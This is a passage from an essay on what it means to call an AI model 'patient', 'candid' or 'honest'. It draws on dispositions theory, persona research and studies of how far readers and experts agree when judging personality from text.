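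For "honest", the reading claim is of little use, because a good liar also seems sincere. The tendency claim is harder to check than it looks, because honesty depends on how an assistant's statements relate to what it holds to be true. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes research that found a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to whether it represents a statement as true. What the model represented as true depended on its persona, but in other experiments, models that convincingly played historical figures kept most of these representations. A model playing Charles Darwin can therefore say things it doesn't represent as true without being dishonest, just as an actor can.

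Calling a model "patient" makes a claim about its tendencies, which is easy to understand, and a claim about its motives, which is obscure. A patient person puts up with something tiresome. We have no good reason to think that explaining something a fifth time is tiresome for a language model, so it may have nothing to put up with. A user who needs the fifth explanation can reasonably ignore the claim about motive.

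### A patient assistant that may write only one sentence

The tendency claim ascribes a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest account, the *simple conditional analysis*:

*x* is disposed to do M when C if and only if *x* would do M if C were the case.

A glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. Similarly, an assistant is disposed to give confused users step-by-step explanations if it would give one to a confused user who wrote to it, even if none ever has.

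Most everyday words for dispositions don't specify the conditions (C) or the manifestation (M). "Fragile" doesn't specify whether twisting counts as well as striking, or whether a house of cards shows its fragility by collapsing. "Candid" doesn't specify when an assistant should speak up or how much it should say. Developers often state some of the conditions, but a single adjective leaves them out, so someone testing whether Claude is "direct" may mark it down for an openness to other views that Anthropic intended. The developer's sentence may also state an aim, such as "Claude should be direct". One evasive reply is then some evidence that Claude isn't direct, but it doesn't count against the developer's sentence.

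Suppose a company builds a help desk on a patient assistant and limits every answer to one sentence in the system prompt. A user who doesn't understand a tax form asks about it for the third time, and the assistant replies, "Copy the figure from box 12 to line 4." The simple conditional analysis implies that the assistant isn't disposed to explain things patiently, because it wouldn't do so if a user were confused. Yet if the company deletes the limit, the same model goes through the form box by box.

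Philosophers call this a *masked* disposition. Mark Johnston (1992) gave the example of a fragile glass in protective packing, which would not break if struck. Alexander Bird (1998) made the same point with antidotes. As *Teleological Dispositions* explains his case, a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it, even when somebody would take the antidote in time. The packing and the antidote prevent the effect without removing the disposition, and the one-sentence limit seems to act on the assistant's patience in the same way.

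In other cases the trigger changes the disposition itself. C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, although it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. A help desk would have a reverse fink if its software moved users from a patient model to a cheaper, curter one as soon as they repeated a question, which is when they need patience. The trait instruction in the cover-letter test is closer to the original electro-fink, since it arrives with the request and makes the assistant candid for that request.

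The behaviour can also come from a *mimicker*, which produces it without the disposition. If a human supervisor rewrote a curt assistant's replies before users saw them, a matching test of those replies would lead us to attribute the supervisor's patience to the assistant.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Lewis revised the analysis to require an intrinsic property of the object (one it has regardless of its surroundings) that would cause the behaviour if the object kept it for long enough. The revision handles the reverse fink, because the first model would have explained the form if the software had left it in place. It doesn't handle the one-sentence limit, where the model doesn't change but still doesn't explain. For masks, Lewis preferred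 to make the condition more specific, much as Choi and Gundersen do.

A developer can follow that advice by replacing "patient" with "explains step by step when a user is confused and nothing limits the length". A tester can check the longer claim by running the same requests with and without a length limit. If readers see only the help desk's one-sentence answers and score at chance on "patient", their scores mainly reflect the limit and are very weak evidence about the model.

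Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, offers a looser approach that may suit character better. On this account, having a trait just means matching a *dispositional stereotype*, or cluster of dispositions, well enough. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes responding angrily to minor provocations and being slow to cool off after a fight. Some failures to match are excusable. For example, if speaking would set off a bomb, a man's silence is no evidence about what he believes. Schwitzgebel suggests asking how wide the range of failures is and how much they matter. The limit excuses the assistant for not going through the form, but it wouldn't excuse a sneer, since one sentence is enough room to sneer or to avoid it. And if every customer meets the assistant under such a limit, the excuse covers nearly all of its conduct, and advertising it as "patient"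 is misleading.

Character also comes in degrees. A language model may answer the same request patiently one time and curtly the next, because its word choice is partly random. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) objected that a simple conditional can't explain how one thing is *more* disposed to break than another. They proposed comparing the proportion of relevant cases in which each would break. For an assistant, this means sampling many replies to many confused users, and stating which kinds of case count as relevant.

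### What bears the trait?

The help desk case also leaves open what is patient or impatient. The obvious candidates are the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the model with its system prompt, the assistant persona, and a single conversation.

The same weights will produce patient replies under one prompt and rude ones under another, so a trait of the weights can only be a tendency over some range of prompts. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers denies that we talk to the model itself, partly because of this inconsistency. His other reasons are that a model is an abstract object and doesn't change during a conversation. The hardware is also a poor candidate for what has the trait, since one processor may handle parts of many conversations at once.

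If the bearer is the model with its system prompt, the one-sentence limit is part of the bearer, so it is less clear that the limit can mask anything. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. *Unfinkable dispositions* argues that dispositional properties have no intrinsic finks or antidotes. On that view, the limit can't mask patience in the help desk, so the help desk isn't patient.

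Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin agree that the conversation matters but think the entity ends if the service switches to another model halfway through, because the new model receives the transcript but not the internal state the old one built up. In one experiment they cite, Claude had already represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. A different model taking over after "His hunger" might end the line with "habit" instead. A single conversation is too short to establish most traits, though. An assistant, like a person, may be patient on one occasion without being patient in general.

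Beckmann and Butlin's contribution is to take personas seriously as candidates. They define a persona as a stable, recognisable profile of dispositions that we can interpret as a character. Part of their evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which had three models play 275 kinds of character and compared their internal activity. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the most important dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

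Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Without changing the transcript, they moved the stored internal activity from the assistant's earlier turns back towards the assistant end of that dimension. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary. If it holds up, a model can be disposed to continue two identical transcripts as different characters, and no reader could detect this from the text.

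However, a trait claim can be trivially true if it is about the persona. If a developer defines the assistant persona as candid, then the persona is candid by definition, just as Sherlock Holmes is observant, and evasive replies show only that the model has departed from the persona. We then have to ask how often that happens, which is again a question about the model and its prompts. A user choosing a product should care about the model with its system prompt. A company that wants to build on the model should care about how the weights behave across the range of prompts it might write.

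### Is the character only a role?

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. The prompt sets a scene, and the model continues the script as the character plausibly would. They compare the model to an improvising actor, who settles the details of the part along the way. For example, if a user asks the model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it needn't pick one. If the user gives up, sees the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

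On this account "it is role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. It is playing a helpful person from 2018, and it neither believes the statement nor lies in making it. The reading claim still holds, and the tendency claim becomes a description of the part the chatbot is currently playing. The motive claim is true only of the character, in the way it is true that Hamlet wants revenge.

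One reply is that the paper deliberately concentrates on base models, while developers now train assistants heavily towards one role. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an account in which a model first learns many personas, and later training selects and refines the assistant. Someone who plays a patient doctor in nearly every conversation gives people as much reason to expect patience as a doctor who really is patient. But a prompt can still displace the usual role fairly easily. In *The Assistant Axis*, Llama 3.3 70B introduced itself as a researcher after being told that it was one. In another exchange, when asked whether it was a language model, it replied that it was, "but I'm also an engineer".

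Fictionalists hold a related view. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) understands conversations with chatbots as make-believe. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats the assistant as a fictional character that the model generates, and denies that the model has the character's mental states. This explains why trait words are useful without assuming anything about a mind. But the user really will or won't send the cover letter with its second paragraph repeating the CV, so a fictionalist still needs the tendency claim to say what the model will do for the user.

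### Is there more to character than the pattern?

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that being extraverted is just being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever produces the pattern. Since this includes feelings, an assistant with no conscious experience would lack part of what we normally mean by "warm". For belief, he suggests adding an asterisk, so that a system has "belief\*" if it has the right behavioural dispositions, regardless of what it feels, if anything. By analogy, calling a model "patient\*" would claim only that it tends to behave patiently. The pattern may also have gaps. A 2015 blog post on Schwitzgebel's site, *how in between cases of belief differ*, observes that we forgive wild inconsistency more readily in traits like extraversion than in beliefs.

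Daniel Dennett's interpretationism extends this approach to motives. On his view, a system has a desire if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it does. Chalmers adapts this test, saying that a model has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had beliefs and desires. For example, an assistant might quasi-desire that the user learn the truth. He leaves open whether quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of our conversations with language models and offers no account that includes conscious experience.

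Dennett's standard may also be too easy to meet. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, never lost its temper, so a lenient interpreter might call it patient. An interpretationist can reply that patience involves more than keeping one's temper. A patient adviser finds a new way to explain a tax form when the old one fails, and ELIZA couldn't explain the form at all. This reply works only if the test covers a wide range of situations, which a matching test of four texts does not.

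Philosophers who think that mental states require internal representations will want to look inside the model as well. Chalmers has proposed a research programme for this, "propositional interpretability", which The Decoder describes as an attempt to find out what an AI system believes, wants or intends. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study that found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much the model favours a task. In the default assistant, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing. If a similar direction showed that the assistant favoured telling users the truth, and removing it made the assistant evasive, that would be much better evidence for the motive claim than the judgments of any number of readers. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue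 that models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act.

The most sceptical view is that trait words don't apply to models at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If that is right, an assistant can't be candid or honest in the full sense, because it never tells anybody anything. Shanahan makes a milder point in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are.

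The argument about meaning is strongest against the motive claim and any trait that consists in sincere assertion. It is much weaker against the tendency claim if we state that claim without the trait word. For example, given a letter with five faults, one assistant may regularly produce text that lets the user find four of them, while another's text lets the user find one. The user has good reason to prefer the first assistant, whether or not either assistant means anything by its text.

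## Does agreement among ordinary readers show that the adjective is right?

If nineteen of twenty readers call the assistant's reply to the cover letter candid, the reply reads as candid. But they could be wrong about whether the assistant will also tell other users unwelcome things. Whether their agreement is evidence about that depends on why they agree.

### What readers can recognise

Readers can often recognise a trait that a prompt has asked for. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assigned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personas that were high or low on each Big Five dimension and had them write personal stories. Readers inferred some of the traits with up to 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Both models are long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. Accuracy fell significantly when readers knew that an AI had written the stories, which remains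 a problem.

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a forced-choice test. The researchers had Llama 3 70B play both characters in hundreds of conversations. Each character had a name, a job, a goal and a line describing its personality as, for example, open, conscientious, introversive, disagreeable and stable. To check that the personalities showed in the dialogue, the researchers asked ten readers to compare pairs of conversations. The prompts for each pair differed in only one of a character's five traits, so readers couldn't rely on a difference in the character's job or goal. The readers decided in which conversation the character was more agreeable, for example, or answered "neither".

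Their answers matched the prompt in 13 of 15 pairs for openness and for agreeableness, 12 for extraversion, 11 for neuroticism and 9 for conscientiousness. With so few pairs, even the order of the traits is uncertain. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would get at least nine right 30% of the time, but at least thirteen only 0.4%. The comparison also covered the characters' private thoughts, in which neurotic characters often used the word "worried", whereas an assistant's user normally sees only the reply.

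Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, used ratings instead. Eight annotators read 288 texts by four models, three annotators to each text, and scored each trait from −2 to +2. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two judges) of 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the trait and the scoring. But the annotators weren't quite ordinary readers, because they had a description of each trait, detailed instructions and a list of reasons to choose from, all of which would bring their answers closer together.

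The same study suggests how agreement can count against the experimenter's label. A GPT-4o classifier, working from the annotators' instructions, found that several models wrote highly agreeable text even when the prompt asked for low agreeableness. Agreeableness was also the trait on which the annotators agreed best. If three readers call such a text kind and the answer key has it as "disagreeable", the readers are probably right, and the model has failed to follow the prompt. (The classifier is only a rough guide, since it put agreeableness at the same level as the annotators did in about 71% of texts.)

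Sophie Körner and colleagues at the University of Mainz (2026) compared people and models both as writers and as judges. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, 70 people and seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, filled in questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism, and described themselves in German. Each person wrote one text and each model wrote ten, for a total of 140. Ten people and six models then rated the writers' traits from the texts. The average correlation between ratings and questionnaire scores was 0.28 for the human judges and 0.33 for the model judges. Both groups did better than chance on every trait except narcissism. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the scores, so the human judges detected the traits only weakly.

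Press accounts differ on whose traits the judges recognised. Asharq Al-Awsat describes the result as being about the human writers, while Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) says it was about text written by AI. The difference matters because a person's questionnaire answers are at least a rough guide to how the person behaves. If the texts were the models' own, the judges only recognised in one self-description the traits a model had claimed in another. Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that the models differed from each other more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in the ratings of their free text. A developer whose assistant describes itself distinctively on a questionnaire therefore can't count on readers to notice the difference.

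None of the four studies is a full matching test. Readers in *ToMATO* had to choose between two texts, and readers in the other three judged one text at a time.

### Readers who know that the author is an AI

The drop in accuracy in *PersonaLLM* is one of several signs that readers respond to their beliefs about the author as well as to the text. In the experiment described in Watson's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten*, about 1,700 people read short stories, half of them with the wrong author named, and judged ChatGPT's stories most favourably when they believed a human had written them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller, 2026) found this advantage only when the AI was labelled as human. In *A moral Turing test*, people's agreement with a model's moral judgements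 varied with who they thought had made them, especially in complex personal dilemmas.

Two panels could therefore each agree internally about a reply but disagree with each other, because one thinks a person wrote it. Users of a commercial assistant know they are talking to a model, so the relevant panel is the one that knows this too. The 80% figure in *PersonaLLM* comes from the less realistic condition, in which readers were not told that a model wrote the text.

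Readers may guess the source even when it is hidden. Körner's human judges distinguished people's texts from models' texts 83% of the time. Eight of the ten judges mentioned length as a clue, and when the researchers reduced the differences in length, accuracy fell to 74%.

### How a whole panel can be mistaken

Readers can agree because they share a stereotype. G. R. Thornton (1944) found that people judged others to be more intelligent when they wore glasses. Michael Argyle and Robert McHenry (1971) found the same effect when viewers saw someone for fifteen seconds, but not when they watched five minutes of conversation. Short sentences could have a similar effect in text. Readers may all associate curtness with candour, and so call a curt reply candid regardless of what it leaves out.

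The model may have learned the same stereotype. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* proposes that a persona description cues stereotypes and trait-consistent answers, because a model builds each response from learned associations and has no personal history to constrain it. The evidence is slight, since it comes from one model family and one short Italian questionnaire. If the proposal is right, a model told to be patient writes what people generally imagine a patient person would write, and readers recognise it as patient because they imagine the same thing. A perfect matching score would then show that the model has learned its readers' idea of patience.

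A *halo effect* occurs when a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same instructor, who was warm in one film and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and foreign accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Taken alone, each group would have appeared to largely agree about his accent.

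Liking also contributes to shared impressions of public figures. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024), Cao and Kosinski had 600 people and ChatGPT-4 rate 226 public figures. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. This agreement is about reputations, and could be just as high if the public were wrong about all 226. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (2024), they predicted people's impressions from the position of each name in GPT-3's internal map of meanings. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.88, but fell to between 0.53 and 0.70 when the researchers controlled for likeability and demographics. That suggests a good part of the shared impression was tied to liking and group membership. The controls may also remove some real information, since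 kind people are likeable partly because they are kind.

Readers seem quite ready to think well of models' writing. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil* reports that Körner's human judges rated the models' texts more favourably than people's on all five dimensions, most of all on emotional stability. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, most participants favoured the models' replies over the human reply on empathy more often than the reverse. The praise may be deserved, since models can write kindly. But a panel that already thinks well of a reply will probably also agree that it is "patient", "honest" and "wise", even if it has less reason to.

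The halo effect may depend on who is on the panel. The experiments in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* link people's liking for a model to how closely its language matches their own personality. A panel of twenty extraverts might therefore share a warm impression of a chatty assistant that a mixed panel would not share.

Agreement can also come from a description that fits everybody. Bertram Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, a sketch supposedly based on their answers. They all received the same sketch, which he had assembled largely from an astrology book. It told them, for instance, that they tended to be critical of themselves. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

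The students were right in a sense, since most people are critical of themselves at times, but the sketch didn't distinguish one student from another. "Helpful" and "thoughtful" have much the same problem when applied to assistants. People who say that "thoughtful" fits one assistant's replies may well say the same of a rival's.

### Right about assistants in general

Lee Cronbach showed in "Processes Affecting Scores on 'Understanding of Others' and 'Assumed Similarity'" (1955) that a judge's overall accuracy about other people mixes several kinds of success. These include *stereotype accuracy*, or knowing which traits are common in people generally, and *differential accuracy*, or knowing how each person differs from that general pattern.

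Suppose independent checks had established the true levels of three traits in two assistants, on a scale from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

| | candid | patient | playful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, true level | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Assistant B, true level | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A reader's rating of either | 4 | 6 | 2 |

This reader knows what assistants are generally like and can't tell these two apart. Yet across all six ratings, her answers correlate with the true levels at 0.89. Twenty readers who shared her picture of assistants would agree perfectly with one another, and each would reach the same correlation.

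Cronbach's method splits each level into parts:

level = overall average + assistant effect + trait effect + remainder.

For playfulness in Assistant A, that gives 1 = 4 + 0 − 2 − 1. The trait effect of −2 means that assistants generally aren't very playful, and the remainder of −1 means that A is even less playful than that would suggest. Splitting the reader's ratings the same way gives the right trait effects and a remainder of zero everywhere. A reader who scores everything high instead gets the overall average wrong, and one who simply likes Assistant A gets the assistant effect wrong.

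Readers can easily achieve stereotype accuracy if assistants are alike, and the nine models that Krishna and colleagues tested ranked traits in similar orders. A developer who reports that readers' descriptions closely fit her assistant should therefore check how well the same descriptions fit another developer's assistant. A matching test in which readers use each word once removes most of the advantage of relying on the stereotype, because readers can't give the same word to both assistants.

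### Reliable panels of unreliable readers

One reader's rating is usually a poor guide to another's, so researchers average many. If the ratings of any two readers correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* readers:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

For ten readers with a mean correlation of 0.2, this is

10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71.

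So if the experimenter recruited another ten readers from the same population, the two panels' averages should correlate at about 0.71, which is respectable given how little any two readers agree.

Averaging works because the readers' individual errors tend to cancel out. A bias they share doesn't cancel. Suppose each rating is the sum of the true trait, a bias common to all readers and an error peculiar to one reader, all independent of one another. If their variances are *T*, *B* and *E*, the average of *k* readers correlates with the true trait at

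√(*T* / (*T* + *B* + *E*/*k*)).

The mean correlation between readers is 0.2 when *T* + *B* is a quarter of *E*, for example when *T* + *B* = 1 and *E* = 4. The correlation is the same however that 1 is split between trait and bias.

| What the readers share | Reliability of ten readers | One reader's correlation with the trait | Ten readers' | A thousand readers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trait | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
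| Half trait, half bias | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Only the bias | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who has only the readers' ratings can't tell which row describes her experiment. Recruiting more readers would raise the reliability in all three rows but would not help in the last. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) uses several model observers to assess a model, much as psychologists collect reports from several of a person's friends. The same limit applies to these observers.

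### What to check the readers against

The experimenter needs a criterion for deciding which row a panel belongs in. With people, psychologists often use the person's own questionnaire answers. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the equivalent with 500 chatbots. They gave the chatbots different personality designs, had them answer personality questionnaires and had people talk to them. The chatbots' answers correlated only weakly with both the traits that people perceived in them and the quality of the interaction.

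Noise in users' ratings could account for part of the weak correlation between those ratings and the questionnaires. If two users' ratings of a chatbot correlated at 0.2, we would expect even a flawless questionnaire to correlate at no more than √0.2 ≈ 0.45 with one user's rating. A weak correlation also doesn't show whether the users or the questionnaires were wrong.

Later work gives more reason to doubt the questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that models' behaviour often doesn't match the traits they report. They compared self-reports with behaviour rather than with users' impressions, so their study doesn't replicate the chatbot experiment. Still, when readers' impressions of a chatbot contradict its questionnaire, the readers may be right. The number of planted faults that a reply names would be a better measure of candour than the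 questionnaire.

### When agreement is good evidence

David Funder argued in "On the Accuracy of Personality Judgment" (1995) that, despite biases of this kind, ordinary people often judge each other's personalities fairly well, and that researchers should study the conditions under which they do. An accurate judgement requires all four steps of his *realistic accuracy model*.

| Step | What it requires in the cover-letter test |
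|---|---|
| Relevance: the target does something that reflects the trait | The letter has serious faults, so the assistant has something unwelcome to say |
| Availability: the judge is in a position to observe it | Readers see the letter as well as the reply |
| Detection: the judge notices it | Readers compare the two closely enough to spot an omission |
| Utilisation: the judge interprets it correctly | Readers don't take rudeness for candour |

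All four steps must succeed, so their success rates multiply. If each one succeeds 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, and if any step fails completely, the whole sequence fails. Showing readers the reply without the letter makes the second step fail, even if they all agree that the reply is candid.

Funder also expected accuracy to depend on the trait, and traits that show openly, such as extraversion, tend to be easier to judge than hidden ones. This is consistent with Körner's judges failing on narcissism, which people have some reason to conceal. By the same reasoning, agreement on "playful" deserves more trust than agreement on "honest", because readers can see a joke on the page but may need to know the subject to notice that a reply is misleading.

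People's writing seems to contain information about their character. In *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* (2026), trait scores that language models derived from people's texts helped predict the writers' daily behaviour and mental health. Readers of such texts could therefore agree because they have noticed something true. We can't safely assume the same of a model's text, because a person's life connects their words with their behaviour, and a model has nothing obviously comparable.

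David Kenny's weighted average model, published in 1991, explains what makes judges agree. In the model, each judge averages impressions of the acts he or she has seen. Two judges agree more if the target behaves consistently, but also for four reasons that are not facts about the target: they have seen the same acts, they interpret an act in the same way, they respond alike to irrelevant information such as appearance, or they have talked to each other.

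It follows that the cover-letter test gets much of its agreement cheaply, because all twenty readers see the same four replies. Suppose that readers rate the candour of many assistants. Let the variance be 1 between assistants, 3 between replies from one assistant, and 4 between readers' impressions of one reply. These figures are also invented. Two readers' average ratings would then correlate as follows:

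| | Both read the same replies | They read different replies |
|---|---|---|
| One reply from each assistant | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Ten replies from each assistant | 0.76 | 0.59 |

When readers all see the same single reply, three quarters of what they have in common concerns that reply and not the assistant. They agree more when each reads a different set of ten replies, and this agreement is much better evidence for a tendency because it must be about something that recurs in the assistant's output.

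The replies should also come from different kinds of task. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* describes research in which models appeared to have different personalities when posting their own content than when replying to others, while people stayed much the same. A panel that read only posts could agree closely about an assistant's character and still be wrong about how it answers users.

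A recurring quality may still be just a habit of style, such as a brisk opening. The experimenter can test this by editing the replies. She keeps each confident "Not ready", removes any mention of the letter's worst faults, and gives the edited replies and the letters to a new panel. Suppose 18 of the 20 original readers called the full replies candid. If 17 of 20 new readers say the same of the edited ones, the original readers were probably responding to the opening. If only five do, the original readers were responding to what the assistant was willing to tell the user.

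## Does agreement among experts settle it?

An experimenter who distrusts her twenty readers might give the replies to experts and treat whatever they agree on as the right answer. This helps only if the experts can see something that lay readers miss. It also isn't obvious what they need to be experts in, since hardly anyone has long training in the character of language models.

### Who is an expert on an assistant's character?

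Personality psychologists know how people use trait words and how ratings go wrong. They also know which traits tend to go together in people, but those traits may not go together in models. A psychologist who sees a neat, careful reply might infer that the writer is dependable, because neat people often are. In a model, neatness and dependability could come from separate parts of training.

The developer knows things outsiders can't easily find out, such as which replies training rewarded and how often the assistant gives in when a user pushes back. But its staff wrote the stated character, so they would struggle to read a reply without looking for the intended trait, and their employer sells the product. Their judgment is most credible when it goes against their employer's interest, as when Anthropic concedes that Claude doesn't always follow its constitution.

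Philosophers are good at noticing that "honest" could refer to a tone, a pattern of conduct or a motive, but they can do this without knowing anything about how a particular assistant behaves. Some also have a position to defend. A philosopher who has argued in print that models can't mean anything is unlikely to call a model's replies honest, however they read.

Heavy users have seen hundreds of an assistant's replies, far more than the four texts in a matching test. However, someone who uses an assistant all day for programming sees little of how it treats a person in distress, and the user's own settings may account for some of the assistant's warmth. Some users are also attached to the assistant and would be sorry to learn that it flatters them.

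For the cover-letter test, the most useful expert may be a recruiter, who will notice if the reply leaves out the one fault that would get the applicant rejected. She can't tell whether the assistant missed the fault or noticed it and didn't mention it, and the experimenter might need to ask the developer about that. A panel that votes on an adjective makes poor use of such knowledge, because every vote counts the same whatever it is based on.

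### A test with two answer keys

The closest precedent for using agreement as an answer key is the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). It treats emotional intelligence as an ability, so its questions need right answers, but a photograph of a face doesn't come with one. Its answer keys are based on other people's answers instead. If 60% of a large sample choose "sad" for a face, a test-taker who also chooses "sad" scores 0.60 on that item, while one who chooses an answer given by 5% scores 0.05. The expert key works the same way but uses the answers of 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion, who volunteered at its conference in 2000.

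*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared the experts with 2,112 members of the general sample and found that both groups chose many of the same answers. People's scores on the expert key and the general-sample key correlate at about 0.96, so in practice it hardly matters which key a tester uses.

The test's predecessor did much worse. Two of its authors supplied its expert key, and the general factor based on that key correlated at only 0.26 with the one based on public consensus. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, but a key based on two people's opinions is unreliable, and some of the improvement may have come simply from averaging the opinions of 21 people.

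Critics objected that consensus doesn't show that an answer is correct. If a face shows contempt, and 30% of people recognise it while 60% mistake it for anger, those who are right earn 0.30 and those who mistake it for anger earn 0.60. A test scored this way can't contain hard questions in the usual sense of questions that most people get wrong. Using experts' answers as the key leaves a similar problem, because someone then has to show that the experts are right. A correlation of 0.96 doesn't show this, because we would expect it if the public knew nearly as much as the experts, and also if the experts shared the public's mistakes.

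The test's developers replied that emotional expressions are social signals, so what people generally take them to mean is a reasonable standard. The experts also agreed with one another more than the public did, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for faces. This is some evidence that the experts were drawing on knowledge, but it is weaker than it looks, because people who have read the same research will tend to agree even if the research is wrong.

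Evidence that the scores predict something important is a better defence of the key than agreement among experts. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovery-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)* (Brackett and Salovey, 2006) reviews the links between MSCEIT scores and important life outcomes. If the scores predict how people fare, the key has captured something useful, though this might be knowledge of what most people think. More recently, two of the test's developers, Mayer and Caruso, and their colleagues (2025) defended "veridical" scoring, which is based on correct answers, in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*. They consider it a sound alternative to keys based on expert consensus or a single theory of emotion.

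The social-signal argument is good support for the claim that a reply *reads* as candid, but it doesn't help identify an assistant that sounds candid while leaving out the worst fault. If 19 of 20 judges choose "candid", a recruiter who noticed the omission and chose "evasive" scores 0.05, the share of judges who chose that answer.

A consensus key also depends on which experts are invited. Suppose 21 experts judge a reply, and the 13 psychologists call it "blunt" while the 8 programmers call it "candid". If the experimenter takes the most popular answer as correct, the key is "blunt". If she had invited three more programmers in place of three psychologists, it would be "candid". Proportional scoring reduces the effect, since the score for "blunt" would only drop from 0.62 to 0.48, but the score would still change even though the reply had not.

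### Picking out Daniel Dennett

Experts can be tested properly when the right answer is known independently. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, describes such a matching test. They trained GPT-3, now a very old model, on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and had people try to pick Dennett's answer from a set that also contained four of the model's.

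The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, so detailed knowledge of Dennett seems to have added little, although these readers are not a typical lay sample. Another 98 ordinary participants tried to distinguish the model's responses from those of an "actual human philosopher" and scored near chance.

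If we assume that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses, and call the rate of recognition *D*, then

0.51 = *D* + (1 − *D*) × 0.2,

which gives a *D* of about 0.39. The predicted 80% would have required 0.75.

On two of the ten questions, experts picked at least one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. An answer key based on the experts' most popular choices would have been wrong on both, and nobody could have detected the errors from the votes alone. The researchers knew the correct answers because Dennett had written them.

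The experts were asked which answer Dennett wrote, so those who chose the model's answer were wrong, though it may have been more typical of him than what he wrote that day. If they had been asked which answer sounds most like Dennett, their choice might have been the best evidence available. In the cover-letter test, the experimenter similarly has a record of which instruction produced which reply, but no record shows whether the assistant is candid.

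### Do experts have the right list of traits?

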